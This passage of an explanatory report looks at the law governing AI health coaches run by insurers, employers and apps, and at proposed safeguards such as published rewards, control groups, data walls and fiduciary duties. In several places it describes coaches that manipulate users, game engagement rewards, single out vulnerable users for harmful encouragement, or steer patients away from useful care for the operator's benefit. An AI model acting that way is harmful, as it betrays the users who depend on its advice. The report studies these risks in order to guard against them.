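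The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces both laws, used to hold that a program wasn't voluntary if workers had to disclose protected information to earn a reward. In 2016, it began allowing rewards or penalties of up to 30 percent of the cost of one person's health coverage. AARP, which represents older Americans, sued that October, arguing that people who couldn't afford the penalty would have to reveal medical information they would rather keep private. AARP put the average penalty at $1,800 to $5,200 a year, according to Manatt's *Court Finds Wellness Regs Too Sick to Stand*.

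*AARP v. United States Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2017) describes an AARP member whose employer paid 1 percent more of the premium for workers who completed a health questionnaire and another 1 percent for those who had a screening. He kept his information private and paid more for insurance. The EEOC argued that he couldn't challenge the rule's full 30 percent limit on incentives because he faced only a 2 percent incentive. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed because the same rule allowed both incentives.

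AARP won in August 2017. Troutman's *EEOC Must Reconsider Its Workplace Wellness Program Rules* explains that the judge found the EEOC had given no reasoned explanation for treating a 30 percent incentive as voluntary. He didn't rule that 30 percent was always coercive or set another figure. The court later struck down the 30 percent provisions, effective January 1, 2019, according to Haynes Boone's *EEOC Wellness Regulations Vacated Beginning in 2019* (2018).

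In January 2021, the EEOC proposed allowing only token rewards, such as a water bottle, for most programs that ask for medical information. It withdrew the proposal within weeks and has apparently not adopted a replacement. A new rule would be harder to defend in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

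An employer's wellness program can comply with the Affordable Care Act's 30 percent limit on incentives and still violate disability law. A conversational AI coach makes a violation more likely because it may ask a worker about her medication or back pain even if no one at the company decided to include a medical questionnaire.

### Which health data does US privacy law protect?

The main US medical privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects health data only when certain organizations hold it. These are health plans, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and companies that handle patient data for any of them. HIPAA can therefore protect a blood pressure reading at a clinic but not the same reading in an app, although many Americans assume that medical privacy law protects all their health data.

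| Operator | HIPAA usually covers | HIPAA usually doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | A health insurer's claims and coaching records | Records held by car and life insurers |
| Employer | A wellness program run through its health plan | A program it offers directly, or sick notes in personnel files |
| App maker | Data it handles for a clinic or health plan | Data from people who download the app themselves |
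| Nonprofit | Patient records at a clinic that bills insurers electronically | Messages to a free helpline |

HIPAA treats platforms the same way it treats app makers. When someone asks a hospital to send their records to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally stops protecting that copy. HIPAA covers government insurance programs such as Medicare as health plans, but it doesn't cover many other public agencies.

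HIPAA also lets health insurers do a good deal to steer their members' behavior. An insurer can use members' claims without their consent to manage their care or to run programs that aim to improve health or reduce costs. But it generally needs a member's written authorization if another company pays it to promote that company's product. That rule would stop an insurer from secretly taking a supplement maker's money to promote its products to Lena, but it wouldn't apply to an independent sleep app.

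Some states have filled part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most organizations in March 2024, requires consent to collect more health data than a service needs. It covers many apps and nonprofits but not government agencies, and it does not protect people acting as employees.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

When HIPAA doesn't apply, the main federal protection is usually the Federal Trade Commission's power to stop "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

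The FTC used this power in its order against General Motors. In 2023, it also accused GoodRx, a drug discount company, of sharing users' health information with Facebook, Google and others after promising not to. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million under a separate rule on health data breaches, without admitting wrongdoing.

Companies take on more legal risk by making promises than by staying silent. If OpenAI's statement that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT were false, the FTC could call it deceptive. A competitor that made no such statement and trained its software to keep people talking would be harder to pursue, because the FTC would probably have to prove substantial injury. Small harms to many people can count as substantial injury, but proving them might require experimental data that only the company has.

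The FTC's power is also limited. It has no general authority over genuine nonprofits or government agencies, and it largely leaves insurance to the states. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company has also broken a specific rule. It can instead impose an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

### Why consent at work is weaker in Europe

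The protection given by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) depends less than HIPAA's on who holds the data. Health data get special protection whether an insurer, an employer, an app maker, a charity or a public agency holds them. An operator needs a legal basis for using the data and an additional justification because they concern health. Explicit consent can provide both, but people must be free to refuse and able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

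Workers rarely have that freedom. European data protection authorities advise employers not to rely on consent in most cases, because workers may fear the consequences of saying no. Consent can be valid in exceptional cases where refusing has no adverse consequences. Consent given in exchange for a $600 insurance discount, like the one Dana's employer offered, would therefore be a poor basis for collecting her weight in Europe, even if she had signed a clear form.

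In 2017, the authorities applied this reasoning to fitness trackers. They advised that an employer could give trackers to its staff, but that only the worker should have access to the resulting health data. The employer should also check that the tracker company handles the data lawfully. In the United States, by contrast, HIPAA would not cover a similar program that an employer ran outside its health plan, though disability law would still restrict the employer's medical questions.

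Consent to a public agency raises the same problem when people depend on the agency for benefits or permits. Unlike companies, governments can instead pass a law authorizing themselves to use health data for purposes such as public health, if the law includes suitable protections.

### What a lawful system can still do

Most of these rules concern disclosure, discrimination, privacy or harm, and few require an operator to reveal or justify what its software maximizes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an American health insurer rewards its software for this year's savings, so the software suggests video appointments instead of an earlier bedtime. The messages are truthful, members can ignore them, and HIPAA lets the insurer use members' claims to choose who receives them. The insurer would probably break none of the federal rules described here unless the messages caused serious harm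 or it had lied about its methods.

An EU rule for online platforms comes closer to regulating the reward. Platforms must explain the main factors their recommendation systems use, and the largest must also assess the serious risks those systems create. But the rule doesn't cover every coaching app, and a list of factors may not show how much weight the software gives to usage time or sales.

Employers face the strictest rules overall. In the United States, they must follow the reward limits and the laws on disability and genetic information, and in Europe they can seldom rely on workers' consent. American health insurers also face substantial restrictions on data and rewards, but they have more freedom to use medical claims to steer members. Car and life insurers answer mainly to state regulators.

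In the United States, federal rules are loosest for nonprofits that offer free advice and don't provide medical care, because they are usually not covered by HIPAA or subject to the FTC's authority. State charity regulators and state attorneys general can still intervene. Consumer apps and platforms have nearly as much freedom unless they mislead people or cause an injury the FTC can prove. Public agencies are also often outside both HIPAA and the FTC's authority, but they must respect constitutional rights and follow the laws that define their powers.

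The differences are smaller in Europe, where the GDPR and the ban on manipulative AI apply to all five kinds of operator. Governments probably have the most freedom there because they can rely on legislation instead of consent. Each EU country also decides whether regulators can fine its public bodies for breaking the AI Act, so a ministry might not be fined for a violation that would cost a company millions.

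## Which safeguards would keep the system working for its users?

Operators could adopt stronger safeguards than the law requires, and governments, unions or large customers could insist on them.

### Goals that users choose and can check

The most basic conflict arises when the operator's goal replaces the user's. A warehouse worker might sign up to sleep better and get software that learns to keep her in the app. To prevent this, the operator could ask her at the start what she wants and which subjects are off limits, such as her weight. It could ask again every three months on a plain settings page rather than in conversation, where the AI coach could talk her into an easier goal.

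A user's stated goal means little if the operator rewards the software for something else. The operator should therefore publish the reward, including the weight of each part, and keep a dated public log of changes. Even a small change in one weight can lead the software to replace advice about bedtime with news about friends' step counts. Journalists and regulators could see such a change in the log and ask about it.

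Medicare does something similar in its ACCESS program, which pays healthcare providers for patients' results. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, told applicants that a target might be a 10-point fall in systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a reading. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* later set the target at 15 points. Both documents are public, so a patient or provider who disputes the new target can see what changed.

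The log also has to record which version of the software the company releases and why, because the company can pick versions that increase screen time even if the software isn't rewarded for it. The goals users can choose from may still leave out what a person needs, such as fewer night shifts.

A system can also wear users down so that they revise a goal, as Alice's assistant did when it soothed her until she no longer wanted to eat well. Showing users their original words whenever they change a goal would at least help them notice when this happens.

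### Permanent control groups

Even if the operator publishes a well-chosen reward for the system, the system may not help anyone. To find out whether it does, the operator needs to withhold it from some randomly chosen people for as long as it runs. One trial before launch isn't enough, because learning software keeps changing and so do its users. An independent body should assign the groups, collect the health data and survey everyone some months later, because the operator has a stake in the results.

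ACCESS has a control group, at least for now. When someone tries to enroll, the provider checks their eligibility with Medicare, which in the first year randomly assigns about one applicant in ten to the control group. Providers must show these people the message in CMS's *Beneficiary Notices*, which explains that they can't enroll for 12 months, that they keep their usual benefits, and that the decision is "not based on anything about you or your health." Medicare assigns people after they apply, so the control group should be as keen to enroll as the patients. That avoids the selection effect that made workplace wellness programs look successful.

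The design has gaps. CMS can change the ratio or end the lottery after the first year. Providers report blood pressure only for patients who enroll, so the evaluators will have to get the control group's readings elsewhere, such as from medical records.

How many people have to go without the service depends mainly on how small an effect the evaluators want to detect. A common rule of thumb for two groups of equal size is:

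n = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

With n people in each group, a study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level. If daily steps have a standard deviation of 2,000 and a coach adds 200 steps a day, the ratio is 10 and its square is 100, so each group needs about 1,600 people.

A large operator can leave fewer people uncoached and still measure the effect of coaching as precisely. The precision of the comparison depends on 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 1,600 people in each, the sum is 1/800. A control group of 889 and a coached group of 8,000 give about the same sum, so with enough participants, the operator needs to leave out only one person in ten.

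Large operators could easily afford the study, which would be too expensive for some small ones. If an evaluator spent $100 on each person's tests and survey, two groups of 1,600 people would cost $320,000. That is 32 cents per user for an operator with a million users. A charity with 5,000 users would pay $64 per user and have to withhold the system from almost a third of them to form a comparison group. Small operators would therefore need to pool their trials or look only for larger effects.

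Control groups can also miss harm to a small share of users. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot therapist singled out the 2 percent of users who would reward harmful encouragement. A control group of 1,600 would include about 32 such people, too few to detect the harm. Including 1,600 of them would require a control group of 80,000. Auditors would do better to search the system's messages for unusual treatment of some users, or to test the system with simulated users who seem easy to exploit.

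A one-year wait is fairer than permanent exclusion, but it is too short to reveal harms and benefits that take years to appear. Some volunteers might agree to wait longer.

Finally, the evaluator should ask people whether they're glad the system changed their habits and compare their answers with what they wanted when they joined. Satisfied users may be more likely to reply, so the evaluator would have to pay people to respond or follow up with a random sample of those who didn't.

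### Walls around coaching data

Someone who tells a coach how much she drinks needs to know that what she says won't affect her insurance premium or her next promotion. A data wall keeps coaching data away from anyone who sets prices, handles claims or makes employment decisions.

An insurer could run its AI coach through a separate organization with its own servers, which the insurer's pricing staff could not access. The servers would log every attempt to open a file, and an outside auditor would check the logs. An employer would get only averages, for groups large enough that nobody could work out one worker's data. To find out whether coaching reduced claims, the insurer could have an independent evaluator link the coaching and claims records and report only the overall result.

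ACCESS relies on HIPAA to keep coaching partly separate from insurance pricing. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* explains that providers need a patient's authorization to use health data for anything unrelated to treatment, payment or "health care operations." They can't make care depend on the patient agreeing. This should stop an app maker from selling a patient's readings to a life insurer without permission. But for health insurers, HIPAA counts setting premiums as part of operations, so it doesn't by itself keep coaching data out of pricing. Other laws do limit how much American health insurers can charge people for being ill.

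An insurer that is barred from seeing a coaching program's records can still learn about participants through rewards. If it gives a discount to members who finish the program, it learns who finished, which can help it predict whose medical bills will be low. Insurers could keep such rewards small, or let an outside body pay them without revealing who earned them.

Car insurance needs a different arrangement, because keeping all driving data out of pricing would remove drivers' financial incentive to drive more safely. Companies could instead offer two separate products, a monitoring device that openly affects prices and a driving coach whose data insurers never see.

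### Leaving and taking the data along

People can protect themselves from a bad operator by leaving, if leaving is easy. CMS lets ACCESS patients quit or switch providers at any time starting 90 days after they enroll. Providers must also offer a standard software connection that lets patients get their records. CMS (2025) said in December that more than 450 participants had joined a related voluntary effort to make health data easier to move.

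Patients who quit still count in the provider's success rate, usually as failures. Counting them gives the provider a reason to keep patients satisfied, but also to make quitting inconvenient. A regulator could require a stop button in every message and forbid operators from canceling rewards people have already earned.

People who switch to a new coach should be able to take their goals, their past messages and a summary of what worked, such as "walks more after evening reminders and ignores contests," along with their step counts, which would be of limited use alone. The operator can provide this summary without revealing how its software works, which it may reasonably want to keep secret. It should then delete its copy of the person's data.

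Making data easy to move could let insurers get around the data wall. An insurer might offer a discount to applicants who export their coaching records and hand them over, and anyone who refused would look as if they had something to hide. The wall's rules therefore have to forbid insurers and employers from asking for the records.

### A duty of loyalty

No list of rules can anticipate every way to exploit a user, so the legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed a general duty. Balkin explains in *A Grand Bargain to Make Tech Companies Trustworthy* that a fiduciary is a person or business that must act in a trustworthy manner in someone else's interest, such as a money manager. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, Balkin (2020) argues that people depend similarly on digital companies that collect and use their data. He wants the law to treat these companies as "information fiduciaries," with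 duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. An insurer with a duty of loyalty couldn't have its coach recommend a video appointment to save money if the member needed to see a doctor in person.

Balkin's best-known critics are Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and the law professor David Pozen. In *Symposium*, they point out that directors of companies like Facebook already owe duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. As long as only advertisers pay Facebook, it has little financial reason to put users first.

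Khan and Pozen also reject the comparison between Facebook and doctors, who give individual advice and need private information to do so. Facebook mainly gives people access to a network, and it chose to make sharing so much data a condition of using it. People also know roughly what they are agreeing to when they see a doctor, whereas surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know it collects data to classify their interests and traits. Khan and Pozen worry most that a duty of loyalty would take the place of reforms aimed at Facebook's business model and dominance.

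Tuch (2020) replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that a company's duties to its users and to its shareholders do not actually conflict. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors may pursue profit only within the law. If a statute required Facebook to be loyal to its users, its directors would have to obey even at shareholders' expense, and those who knowingly broke the statute could be liable. Financial firms already owe duties to both clients and shareholders, and Tuch finds no court or regulator in finance that has treated having both as a problem.

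Tuch's reply largely answers the legal objection, but a company could still earn more by being disloyal if it expected to get away with it. Tuch argues that strong self-interest is a reason to impose fiduciary duties, but acknowledges that supporters need to be more specific about what those duties are. A post on TeachPrivacy responds that Khan and Pozen took the idea "far too literally," because lawmakers can adapt parts of fiduciary law to privacy without importing all of it.

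Serwin, Richards and colleagues argue in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* that Delaware law already requires directors to oversee their company's use of personal data, because the business depends on it. But directors owe that duty to the company, not to its users. The duty gives them a reason to prevent a scandal, but little reason to drop advice that is legal, profitable and slightly worse for the people who follow it.

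An AI coach is more like a doctor than Facebook is, because it gives individual advice and needs private information to do it well. Several recent papers apply the duty to AI agents and assistants:

- *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, but notes that they can deceive and manipulate users.
- *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes loyalty from helpfulness. An AI shopping assistant might find someone a good coat but hide a better one that pays no commission. The paper cites a shopping service that receives a 20 percent commission.
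- *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a company can give its AI agent secret instructions that conflict with what the user asks for.
- *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that a loyal assistant should disclose conflicts of interest, and that a conflict may have to be removed or be a reason to refuse service.
- *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places the duty on developers, who shouldn't let their interest in engagement, retention or revenue drive designs that put users' welfare second.

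These proposals would clearly forbid the coach that secretly earned money by selling Lena supplements. Other cases are harder because loyalty could mean obeying people or acting in their best interests, a question that *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) raises. If a heavy drinker tells his coach never to mention alcohol, an obedient coach will stay silent, while one that pursues his best interests may keep nagging him. Lawmakers could start with a narrower rule against advice that harms users to benefit the operator or its sponsors. Even that rule would be hard to enforce without access to the reward and the log of changes.

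### Paying for audited results

An operator that earns money only when people get healthier has less reason to care about screen time. The CMS ACCESS model is a large test of this idea. It launched on July 5, 2026, and will add heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, substance use disorders and tobacco cessation in spring 2027 (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*).

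CMS had accepted 160 organizations into Medicare's ACCESS model by September, including online clinics, app developers and makers of wearable devices (Payerchin, 2026, *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume*). Private payers covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt similar payments. The first patients won't complete their 12 months until July 2027, so it is too early to know whether the program works.

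For a new patient with high blood pressure, a provider can earn up to $360 in the first year. Medicare's share is $288, and the patient owes the rest unless the provider waives it. Medicare pays half of its share during the year and withholds the other half until it has the results. A provider earns the full amount if at least 50 percent of its patients meet all their targets. If 40 percent do, it earns 40 ÷ 50, or 80 percent, which is about $230 per patient from Medicare. Medicare can't cut its share by more than half, but CMS may expel providers that do badly. CMS plans to raise the 50 percent threshold as providers gain experience.

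The easiest way to cheat is to choose patients who will succeed anyway. The table compares two invented patients under the current rules.

| | Ray | Irene |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 133; must fall below 130 | 160; must fall to 145 |
| Weight | Not obese; must not gain more than 5% | Obese; must lose 5% or no longer be obese |
| Cholesterol | No target | High; must fall by 30 points or below 100 |
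| Blood sugar | No target | Prediabetes; must end below the diabetic range |
| Maximum first-year payment | $360 | $360 |

Ray might reach his blood pressure target by chance, because readings vary from day to day. If Irene had an independent 70 percent chance of meeting each of her four targets, she would have only a 24 percent chance of meeting them all. CMS says that setting targets relative to each patient's starting point reduces the incentive to avoid difficult patients. That helps, since Irene doesn't have to get below 130, but the consulting firm McDermott+ points out in *Assessing ACCESS* that payments don't rise for sicker patients, so the payment is the same for her and Ray.

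Other rules make it harder for providers to drop patients like Irene. Providers can't exclude an entire condition, and can remove a patient only in limited circumstances, such as when the patient moves away. But they can advertise directly to patients, and software could learn to find more people like Ray.

Providers could also exploit the timing of measurements. They can submit a final blood pressure reading up to 90 days before the end of the year or 60 days after it, and a later rise doesn't cancel an early success. A provider that took many readings could submit the lowest. For depression, providers can report success up to 180 days early. These results are based on patients' own answers, so a coach that made patients reluctant to disappoint it would look effective. CMS collects later readings to look for such problems, and can audit providers at random or when their data look odd.

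Another rule could lead the coach to act against its patients' interests. To avoid paying twice for the same care, Medicare cuts a provider's payment if more than 10 percent of its patients get certain services elsewhere, such as a new physical therapy evaluation for back pain the provider is already treating. Patients can still get these services elsewhere, but a coach rewarded for avoiding the penalty could learn to discourage them from doing so.

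Paying for the difference a provider makes would solve part of the problem. If 50 percent of a provider's patients met their targets and 35 percent of a similar control group did, Medicare would pay for the extra 15 percentage points. Recruiting Ray would then be less profitable, because people like him in the control group would often succeed too. Most providers are too small to have their own control group, so Medicare would need to build a national one and adjust for patients' initial health.

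### Divided roles or an assistant of one's own?

An operator that sets its own goals and judges its own results can weaken any of these safeguards. One solution is to divide the roles. A city council might approve a list of goals, such as more walking and less smoking, and ban political messages. A company or charity would run the coach, and users would choose their own goals from the list. An auditor with its own budget would manage the control group, check the data wall and have the power to suspend the system.

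ACCESS only partly divides the roles. CMS sets the targets, private organizations treat the patients, and an independent evaluator will study the results. But CMS also selects and pays the providers, runs the lottery, and hopes to save money. If the program saved money by discouraging useful care, an auditor that answered to someone other than CMS would be better able to report it.

Dividing the roles can create new problems. When a message harms someone, the council may blame the company, which may blame the goals it was given. The contract should therefore name one body that must answer complaints by a deadline. The council could also approve a goal as vague as "well-being," which would permit almost anything. An auditor that depended on the company for its fees might be lenient with it.

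The alternative is an assistant that the user pays for and controls. It would follow goals she set and stop when she told it to. It would keep her data on her own devices, and no insurer or employer would need to see anything she told it. It could also help her deal with other operators, for example by pointing out that her employer would save money if she followed the employer's advice.

She would still depend on the company that trained the assistant, which may want her to keep subscribing and could give it instructions she can't see. She also couldn't easily tell whether the assistant worked. If her daily step count had a standard deviation of 2,000 and the assistant added 200 steps a day, then by the rule of thumb she would need about 1,600 days with it and 1,600 without it to detect the effect, or nearly nine years in total.

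| | Divided roles | User-controlled assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the goal | The user, from an approved list | The user |
| Main remaining conflict | Funders want savings or good headlines | The maker wants renewals |
| Who can measure the effect | The auditor, with a control group | Hardly anyone, unless users pool their data |
| Who benefits | Everyone the program covers | People who can pay and set it up |

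A personal assistant suits private goals, such as sleeping better, because the user gets most of the benefit and can judge some of it herself. It is less suitable for promoting vaccination, which also protects people who never use the assistant.

The two approaches can be combined. An independent auditor could compare several assistants in a proper trial, using data from users who agreed to share it, and a government could give people on low incomes a voucher for any assistant that passed. The vouchers would give the government some influence over which assistants people used, so the auditor would need to be independent of the government as well as the companies.
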